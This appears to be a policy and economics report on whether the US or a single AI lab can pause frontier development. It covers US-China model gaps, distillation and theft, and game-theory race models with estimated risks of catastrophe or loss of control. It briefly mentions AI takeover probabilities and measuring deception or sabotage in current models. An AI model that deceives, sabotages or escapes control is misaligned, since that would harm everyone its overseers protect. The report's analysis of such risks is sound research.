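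The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had lagged closed ones by four months since January, or eight points on the index. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is about seven months of progress. The lag in months was shorter because the frontier had recently risen faster than usual, so a follower can be only a few months behind and still have a large gap in capability to close.

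The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind the best American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of the benchmarks had questions that developers could not have trained on. Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead.

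Kimi K3's measured lag depended on the test. scaling01 put it at about a month and a half on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that gives much weight to short coding and agent tasks. On Epoch's index, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Projecting the trend forward, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview about eight and a half months after that model's announcement, and the Chinese frontier as a whole to take 11 months. These projected lags are about twice the lag measured on Epoch's index.

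Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. Someone who wants a pause mainly because of cyberattacks should therefore assume a longer American lead than the general indexes indicate.

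The newest figures conflict on how far Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leading models. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that it had matched an earlier frontier score 93 days late. Three days later the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), pointed out that it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. It fell from fourth in the world to 12th after Artificial Analysis added harder engineering and science tasks and more unpublished questions in October. Easier tests probably understate the lead because they leave the strongest models less room to outscore the rest.

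Percentages are even less useful. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, but the effect of a pause depends on how many months of work that gap represents. Together, the measurements in months support a backward-looking gap of three to eight months in 2026 and a forward-looking gap that is probably longer. These measurements leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, according to scaling01.

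### The lead that computing power should give

The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in models. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate suggests that if the United States tightened its chip restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic says new policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but in May it put the actual lead at "at least several months".

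Anthropic doesn't derive the 12 to 24 months from the chip figures, but an earlier rule of thumb gives a similar result. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, and says that America already had a tenfold advantage. If both statements are right, Chinese developers are several months closer to American developers than their computing power alone would allow.

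Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show the same pattern. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 computing operations to train Grok 4, which scored 147 on Epoch's index in July 2025. Four months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 after training with less than a hundredth as many operations. Epoch calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, and computing power isn't the only thing that matters, even among American companies. But followers can clearly get close to the frontier with much less computing power than the leaders used. They may be copying the leaders, using their chips more efficiently, or both.

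### How knowledge passes from leader to follower

In the LessWrong forum article *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown should ask what the gap between American and Chinese models would become if America slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. Sources of the second part include smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers (practice tasks for trial-and-error learning), espionage, returning staff and the use of American models as research assistants.

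An American pause would leave much of that second part in place. Smugglers could still deliver chips, suppliers could still sell training environments, and Chinese researchers could still write code with existing American models. The pause would cut off only the sources that depend on new American progress. Even if most Chinese capability came from the United States, a pause might therefore slow Chinese developers by much less than that share suggests.

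Distillation, too, still partly works after a leader pauses. A Chinese company can keep training on the answers of a model that its American developer has stopped improving, and those answers become less useful only as the company's own model catches up. Distillation therefore helps a follower reach a paused leader but not pass it.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but little evidence of how much they gain. Anthropic traced millions of exchanges to fraudulent accounts. It also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who said it spares them from building their own data pipelines. Both statements suggest that distillation matters, but neither includes an estimate of how many months it saves. The blogger scaling01 looked for its effect in test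 scores and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. But catching up may be easier than leading, and companies can train specifically for well-known tests, so scaling01 did not consider this a good estimate of the gain from distillation.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. This is plausible, since distillation copies only the abilities that appear in the original model's outputs, and American companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks. But Moonshot may also have put more effort into popular coding tests than into hacking.

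American and Chinese developers build on each other's published work. The transformer and Meta's Llama models helped Chinese developers, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, gives the example of the coding company Cursor, whose own model turned out to be a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5. Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with their major releases. During an American pause, Chinese labs could keep learning from each other, which would limit the slowdown. American researchers could read the same papers and use the methods when they restarted.

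Staff who move take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. This could spread a lot of knowledge, because about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, according to Graylin, and those who work abroad may return. But that figure doesn't measure how much knowledge they actually pass on. An American pause would not erase what they already know, though it would leave them with fewer new American discoveries to share.

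The effect of theft depends on what the thief takes. A follower that steals a training method speeds up for a while but still has to build the model, whereas one that steals the finished model removes the lead in a day. A pause limits that loss to the models that exist when it begins. Public evidence about how often theft happens is poor. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, and a leak of the source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, but neither shows that a Chinese laboratory obtained a frontier model.

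### How much Chinese progress depends on America

Graylin rejects the claim that theft and distillation explain most Chinese advances. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and laboratories everywhere distill their own and each other's models. Graylin also puts the American lead at two or three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that it shrank while the United States was tightening its chip controls. On this view, a pause would barely slow China, and the American lead would soon be gone.

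*America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, takes seriously the opposite possibility, that the United States might slow AI development worldwide without a treaty if Chinese companies mostly follow American models. It describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much each new foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones, which would help settle the question.

Graylin's evidence shows that China has the talent to continue alone, but the number of papers is a poor measure of frontier research, and even a highly skilled laboratory can save months by copying. China's results are also better than its computing power would predict, which suggests that it gets substantial outside help. Chinese developers seem unlikely to continue at full speed after an American halt, but nobody has shown that they would slow to half speed.

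How much a pause by one actor slows the others may also change over time. 祁 observes that American companies are now trying to stop their capabilities from spreading, which forces followers to rely more on their own models, data and methods. If the companies succeed, the American lead should grow. But a later American pause would slow Chinese developers less, because they would already have learned to do without American help.

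### The model in "Agreements Have a Clock"

The arithmetic above assumes the follower moves at a fixed speed after the leader stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) lets that speed change. Gan's model measures capability on a scale from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed covers the scale in 18 months, but the second half takes only about three of them because better models and more computing power speed up research.

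In the simplest model, the follower's speed is a + δG, where a is its speed from its own research alone, G is its distance from the leader, and δ is the share of that distance it closes each month by copying. The term δG covers distillation, published methods and all other borrowing, and it shrinks as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped.

If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at that moment. A follower that had been keeping pace has a raw lag of G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The catch-up time divided by the raw lag is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is close to 1 for a follower that copies little and grows without limit as the follower relies more on copying.

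Gan assumes the AI Futures Project's estimate of a one-year catch-up time and calculates what share of the follower's initial progress must come from copying. The share is 94% for a raw lead of four months, 80% for six months and 58% for eight months. In the full model, where computing power and research productivity grow, it is 81% for a six-month lead. Gan says this share is not a measurement. It also can't confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate, because it is derived from that estimate.

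In this calculation, a six-month lead gives a year of breathing space only if copying the leader supplies about four fifths (81%) of Chinese developers' current progress, and only if that contribution fades as they draw level. If copying supplies 61%, they catch up in about nine months. At 41% they need seven and a half months, and with no copying they need six. The evidence on distillation and other channels doesn't establish a share as high as four fifths.

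#### How much delay a pause produces

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not the leader is using it for research, so a pause delays the most advanced AI by much less time than the pause lasts. Gan reports the result for a 36-month pause, and the other results in the table come from the same equations. Times in the table run from the start of the pause, which begins as soon as AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

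| Length of the leader's pause | First country reaches the end of the scale | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | None |
| 12 months | Month 23 | 5 months |
| 24 months | Month 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months |
| Leader never restarts | Month 48 | 30 months |

After a year's pause, the leader covers in 11 months what would otherwise have taken 18. Opponents of a pause warn about this kind of overhang, and here even a one-year pause produces a large one. The leader still has a full year to study its existing models, but then moves through the more dangerous ones faster. The result depends on companies still buying chips at the same rate while they can't train with them. If investors lost interest during the pause, the delay would be longer.

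The follower catches up after 12 months, but the leader can pause for three years and still finish first. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. This is reassuring only if a temporary Chinese lead is harmless, and a country that feared an attack or attempted coercion during those years would not want to take that chance.

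#### What slowing alone does to the risk

Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's illustration, in which a leader at full speed runs a 75% risk. Adding a follower that also races raises the total risk to 80%, assuming the danger ends once either country finishes. Gan calls that assumption substantive. It might hold if the winner could use its AI to prevent a disaster elsewhere. In the last column, Gan drops the assumption and the follower continues to the end.

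| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research computing to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses 5% of computing for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
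| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

A year's pause helps a lot in the first column and very little in the second, so the case for going first depends largely on whether a careful winner can protect everyone from a careless follower. It also depends on how the leader uses the time, since a pause without safety research lowers the risk by only nine points. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% would fall to 47%, which gives a leader that pauses alone a strong reason to publish its safety work.

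In the first column, a risk ceiling and a rule against using new models for research both make things worse than an open race. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower can catch up with equally powerful systems but less safety knowledge. The AI Futures Project, which proposed both ideas, thinks late delays are the most valuable. That may be true for the leader's own systems, since in Gan's model, when there is no rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk to 65% and the rule lowers it to 68%.

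A leader that slows down can keep a lead it would eventually lose by stopping. In Gan's model, the leader devotes half of its computing power to capabilities at full speed. It could cut that share to about 0.86% and never fall behind, because the follower has so little computing power. If the leader cut the share to 0.5% and devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But staying barely ahead is not especially safe. Near the minimum share, the process takes almost four years, and most of the risk comes from the follower.

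The leader can also gain time by making itself harder to copy. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader then pauses for as long as it can while staying ahead, the risk in the first column falls from 29% to 18%. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, for example by restricting its chips, adds only a month and a half to the catch-up time.

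#### Why a joint pause can last longer

In this model, pausing together is hardly better than pausing alone for the first year. A 12-month joint pause lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 29% if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps more because the joint pause can continue, lowering the risk to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months, again provided that the first to finish ends the danger.

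The "clock" in Gan's title measures how long such an agreement can hold. The countries' capabilities stay fixed, but their computing power grows, so a follower that cheats can catch up faster the later it starts. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning, 8.6 if it starts after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, including what each government thinks control of AI is worth.

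Gan assumes the follower's plans are fixed in advance, but a real government would react to the leader's pause. If Beijing saw a chance to take the lead and obtained much more computing power, the United States could have far less time to pause before China caught up. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing.

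## What game theory says about slowing down alone

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who holds back alone gets the worst payoff by definition. Economists and philosophers have built models of AI races in which the payoffs instead depend on how dangerous it is to rush, how much the winner gains and how rivals react. In some of these models, a firm that cares only about itself does better by slowing down alone.

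### When slowing down is in a firm's own interest

A firm that races may win a prize, and it may help cause a catastrophe that it suffers along with everyone else. If it slows down, both become less likely. This is in the firm's own interest when

(catastrophe probability removed) × (the firm's own loss from a catastrophe) > (chance of winning given up) × (the prize).

Winning here means finishing first with a system that works, because a firm gets no benefit from the prize after a catastrophe. Suppose that slowing down reduces the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and that the firm considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good. The reduction in risk is then worth 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 prizes, so the firm should slow down if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than 20 percentage points. A firm with a 40% chance of winning should slow down if its chance would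 fall to 25%, but race if it would fall to 15%.

The answer depends heavily on whose loss counts. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, which may be less than the prize. If their loss is a third of the prize, avoiding the same 2 points of risk justifies giving up only 0.7 points of winning chance. Founders and staff could also lose their lives and their families, so a founder-controlled company might slow down when one that answers only to investors would not.

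A restriction must also lower the risk to the world as a whole, after rivals have reacted. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the LessWrong forum, models two sides that each decide whether to build superintelligence, where the first to build it settles everyone's fate. If the rival refrains, refraining is also the better choice once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, both sides would keep an agreement to refrain out of self-interest.

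But if the rival builds anyway, its system is as likely to kill everyone as the first side's would have been. Refraining then removes no risk, so it isn't worthwhile however large the potential loss. Restraint by one side can be worthwhile only if a second racer adds danger, either by making the first one hurry or by building a dangerous system of its own.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the case in which competitors make each other hurry. Each of *n* teams has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

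A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures hostility, from *e* = 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to *e* = 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won one time in *n* anyway. The gain equals the added risk when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more hostility make disaster more likely. A larger *μ* makes it less likely, because ability then matters more than cutting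 safety.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
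| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to take them to stay in front. Adding competitors usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

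Armstrong and colleagues' equations also cover a case they don't discuss, in which one team unilaterally becomes more careful. Take two fully hostile teams that know nothing about either team's ability, so that each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one switches to full safety and the other doesn't notice, the careful team's chance of winning without a disaster falls from 25% to 12.5%, while the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 44%. The switch would benefit the careful team if it considered disaster more than twice as bad as winning is good, but a fully hostile team in this model considers disaster no worse than losing.

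If the other team sees the change and believes it will last, it no longer needs to cut as many corners to win, and its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls to about 12%, and the careful team wins a third of the time, up from the quarter it could expect in the race. A credible public commitment would therefore leave even a selfish team better off. This doesn't work with five hostile teams, because the other four would raise their safety only from 0.20 to about 0.25, and the careful team would almost never win.

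Roussel and colleagues extend this approach to two states and allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. A pausing state can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to very careful development than to a complete stop.

One game-theory model gives separate thresholds for pausing together and pausing alone. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. Under the model, a state should pause alongside its rival if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while its rival races, it must consider a catastrophe about nine times as bad as winning is good.

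A lead changes this considerably. A state that would win 90% of the time if both raced would still win about two thirds of the time after pausing alone, so it should pause if a catastrophe is at least about as bad as winning is good. The state behind it should pause alone only if a catastrophe is at least about 17 times as bad. If both consider it twice as bad, the leader should pause and the other state should race. A country may therefore race because it is behind, not because it fears catastrophe less than a leader that pauses.

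### A leader that waits and a follower that races

The same division of roles appears in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger unless the more capable firm is beyond the level that safety research has reached. If it is, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow with the gap.

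In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profits grow at rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrink at rate *β* when its rival does, until a disaster happens. They assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They also assume that the firms care only about profits.

Only the leader's capability creates danger in this model, so the follower can race without adding risk until it catches up. In the pattern Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. Once both firms are level with safety research, they advance together at the speed of that research.

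The leader deliberately gives up its lead because, once the follower catches up, going further would endanger the follower's own profits. The follower also has no reason to slow down before then, since the leader would have to wait longer and would find waiting less attractive.

Whether this pattern holds depends on how the danger compares with the profits a firm gives up. Suppose *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10%, *g* is half of racing speed, and the risk is constant once the leader passes the safe level. A firm that alone slows to the speed of safety research gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 10% a year. If both firms slow down, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 5% a year, because its rival also takes less business from it.

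If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms race, and two firms level with safety research can't keep pacing together. Between 5% and 10%, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, permanent racing isn't stable, because a leader level with safety research gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. When the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant risk and use the same thresholds.

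In the middle range, whether a firm gains by slowing down depends on how its rival responds. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until an unresponsive rival catches up is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. The loss is small because the leader can resume racing once its rival draws level. Two firms that start level with safety research would each do about 16% better by pacing together than by racing. This supports Irving's plan to pause first and resume if nobody follows, although the percentages come from parameters that Fudenberg and Koh chose for illustration.

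The leader also has to slow down early enough, because waiting may remove its incentive to do so. In the game-theoretic model, AI systems already beyond the safe level remain dangerous during a pause. A leader that has gone too far past that level therefore does better by continuing to race than by pausing, which would leave it exposed to danger for a long time without growing. Patient firms and faster safety research make pacing easier to sustain.

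#### What rivals can see

Fudenberg and Koh then consider the case where firms keep new models secret until they deploy them. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can build a lead before its rival responds. If models stay secret for six months and safety research advances at half the speed of racing, the cheating firm gains a three-month lead. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough, and evaluators embedded in the firms could shorten it.

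This is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that more knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models deal with different kinds of knowledge. In the older model, teams learn how able their rivals are before deciding how much risk to take, while in the newer one they learn whether a rival is keeping to a safe speed. Evaluators might reveal both, so they would be sensible to publish whether a company is keeping its commitments and say less about how close it is to a breakthrough.

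*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, identifies another drawback of visibility. In its model, a firm that stops can't restart, its rival learns of the stop after a random delay, and some rivals would never stop. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster. But if they learn of it quickly, each may prefer to continue until it sees the other stop, which can prevent them from stopping together. If they learn of it even faster, stopping first can become worthwhile.

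Stopping first can make sense even when a firm has little trust in its rival. In the paper's main example, racing firms would last one year on average before a disaster. Stopping first is then better than racing forever if there is at least a 17% chance that the rival is the kind of firm that would respond, even if the rival takes two years on average to notice. Racing is worth so little here that a small chance of safety outweighs it. A firm that thought the danger was modest would need much more confidence that its rival would respond.

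### A prize for one and a catastrophe for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to race. It models three laboratories moving along the same capability scale as the countries in Gan's other model. The scale ends with AI that surpasses human scientists. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

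In a model of three competing laboratories, one eventually wins a commercial prize worth three times the rest of its value. The winner doesn't have to finish first, but a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from one third to 55%. A catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys the value of all of them.

Each laboratory therefore has reason to race for the prize but also to slow down because of the shared danger. To weigh these, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule that slows all three equally, a reduction of 0.25% a month is enough. (Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when the risk is small.) One of the laboratories will still win the prize, so delay costs the industry only the return lost by waiting.

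A laboratory that decides for itself demands *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage from a month's head start, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this is about 8.3% a month, 33 times as much. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this, and another 0.5 arises because each laboratory ignores the harm to the other two.

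| What the laboratories do | Share of computing power for capability research | Time to the end of the scale | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06%, with rivals at 35% | 69 months, with rivals at about 20 | 57% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow the best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
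| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A laboratory that slows down alone to the pace of the best common rule achieves about a quarter of that rule's reduction in risk. The risk of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, but the laboratory still loses more than it gains. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe and winning the prize falls from about 8% to about 0.5%, a loss of nearly 8 points. Apart from the prize, a catastrophe would cause the laboratory a loss equal to a third of the prize's value, so the 18-point reduction in risk is worth only as much to it as 6 points of winning chance.

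The rivals slow down somewhat in this case because they have one fewer serious competitor, but Gan shows that this does not always happen. With three laboratories, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a laboratory's value, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan uses a prize exactly at this threshold. Expecting competitors to slow down when one company does therefore requires an assumption about the value of winning.

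#### Why a voluntary accord leaves the race as it was

The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory in Gan's model has as much to gain from racing as before. If the Accord's audits led all three laboratories to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe would be 54%. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%. A voluntary pledge to go slowly would not last, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

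Sharing research could also weaken competition, even without a limit on speed. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. But foreign developers could read those publications too, so the policy is risky for a country worried about its lead.

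Gan's result is a good reason to doubt that audits alone will slow anyone down, but the exact percentages are less reliable. In the model, a laboratory can use 75% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, leaving none for customers, because customers' payments don't affect its choices. A real company needs revenue. Leaving out customers also helps explain why the best common rule nearly stops capability research for almost six years.

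The fixed shares are a more important limitation for anyone considering a pause. A laboratory in this model can't stop for three months while ahead and then resume, as several proposals would have it do. The figure of about a quarter therefore applies to a laboratory that stays slow throughout. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is a better guide to temporary restraint, but its model has only two firms.

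### Why society would want more restraint

The firm in the earlier example can remove 2 percentage points of risk and considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good. If slowing down would reduce its chance of winning by 30 points, it values the added safety at 0.2 prizes and the lost chance at 0.3, so it races. But its rivals would gain those 30 points, so society would lose only from the delay itself and any harm from having a different winner.

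Society also gains much more from the extra safety than the firm does. If a catastrophe would do everyone else harm equal to 1,000 times the value of the prize, cutting the risk by 2 percentage points is worth 20 prizes to them, a hundred times what it is worth to the firm. So the firm counts a loss that is mostly a transfer to its competitors and ignores most of the benefit.

Delay also harms people outside the firm, such as patients who get treatments late, and the firm ignores this too. Society would therefore want the firm to go faster unless the danger to outsiders is larger than their benefit from having AI sooner. With the death rates discussed earlier, removing even 2 percentage points of extinction risk would easily justify a year's delay for people alive today. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' combined profits, so it counts neither the danger to outsiders nor their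 benefit.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that if a catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out of each player's decision. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither player, and it makes more of the races that rational players enter harmful on balance.

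Tan's result conflicts with the models in which greater danger favours restraint, and the reason is the same as in the LessWrong post. The second player in Tan's race expects the same ruin whether or not it waits, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. This assumption fits two equally careless developers who are both about to finish, but not a leader whose pause gives it time to make its own system safer, or whose rivals would take fewer risks if it slowed down.

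Liability is one way the law can bring a firm's interest closer to society's, because it raises the firm's loss from a catastrophe. In Tan's two-player model, each player considers only its own loss of D, although the two together lose 2D, so liability has to reach 2D to stop harmful races. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers because they can't know in advance that a failure would kill everyone. Liability has limited force without compulsory insurance, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

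Sharing the prize reduces what a firm gives up by slowing down. Suppose the winner among three firms had to give a quarter of the prize to each of the others. The winner would keep half, only a quarter of the prize more than each loser received, so the firm in the first example would accept a fall of about 80 points in its chance of winning instead of 20. The firms could agree to this in advance, although the one that expected to win would have the least reason to sign.

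### Which assumptions matter and what anyone can measure

Every result above depends on how much danger speed adds, which nobody can measure directly. Gan tries 25% as well as the AI Futures Project's 75%. The lower figure is the probability a group of forecasters gave for an AI takeover by 2100, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. At 25%, a laboratory that decides for itself demands about seven times as much safety from a month's delay as the common rule does, down from 33 times at 75%. Below about 12%, the model can't explain why laboratories would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research. Incident records and tests of current models can show whether AI is becoming harder to control, but they don't give the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

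Slowing down is useful only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh assume that this progress happens at a constant rate, and Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the remaining danger by almost two thirds. Without this progress, Gan's laboratories would only be exposed to dangerous models for longer if they slowed down, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them. Researchers can measure whether a method reduces deception or sabotage in current models, but not in more capable ones that don't exist yet, so a company can only estimate how much a month's delay would improve safety.

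Several models also assume that the race ends when somebody wins, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own dangerous system. No experiment can test whether the loser would do so before such systems exist. The length of the dangerous period is equally uncertain. In Gan's two-country model, doubling it raises the risk after the leader pauses alone from 29% to 49%.

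The value of a head start is easier to study. Gan assumes that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research and sets the value to match, without estimating it from market data. If a head start mattered half as much, they would spend only 8%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. Companies know how many customers they lose when a competitor releases a better model, and regulators could ask them. But such data would describe today's market, and winning might be worth far more if the prize were control of superintelligence.

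The models also treat each company or country as a single rational player. A real company has investors, founders and staff who would lose different things in a catastrophe, and a president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. Experiments can test how people behave under competitive pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect its title describes, which fits the prediction that laggards take more risks. But people playing a game for small stakes may not behave like executives or heads of state.

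How quickly rivals would notice a slowdown is the easiest of these factors to measure, and a company can change it by itself. Evaluators could record when a company finishes training each model, when it begins using the model internally, and when outsiders learn of it. Those dates would show how large a lead a competitor could build in secret. If a company published its dates before slowing down, rivals could more easily confirm the slowdown and respond to it.

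## Whether a company can afford to slow down alone

Executives usually say that a company that slows down alone will lose customers to better models, ambitious researchers to competitors, and investors' funding for data centres, until the business is no longer viable. Lotz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. If that disadvantage could bankrupt a company, slowing down would also defeat its own purpose, because the company could no longer do safety research.

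### What a company stands to lose

Anthropic's finances show why the warning is plausible. According to press figures collected in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of about $690 million. By September it had promised to spend about $900 billion in future years, mostly on computing. It expected to spend about $70 billion in the coming year, more than twice its annual revenue at the first-half rate. A company with these commitments has to keep growing, and much of its growth comes from releasing better models.

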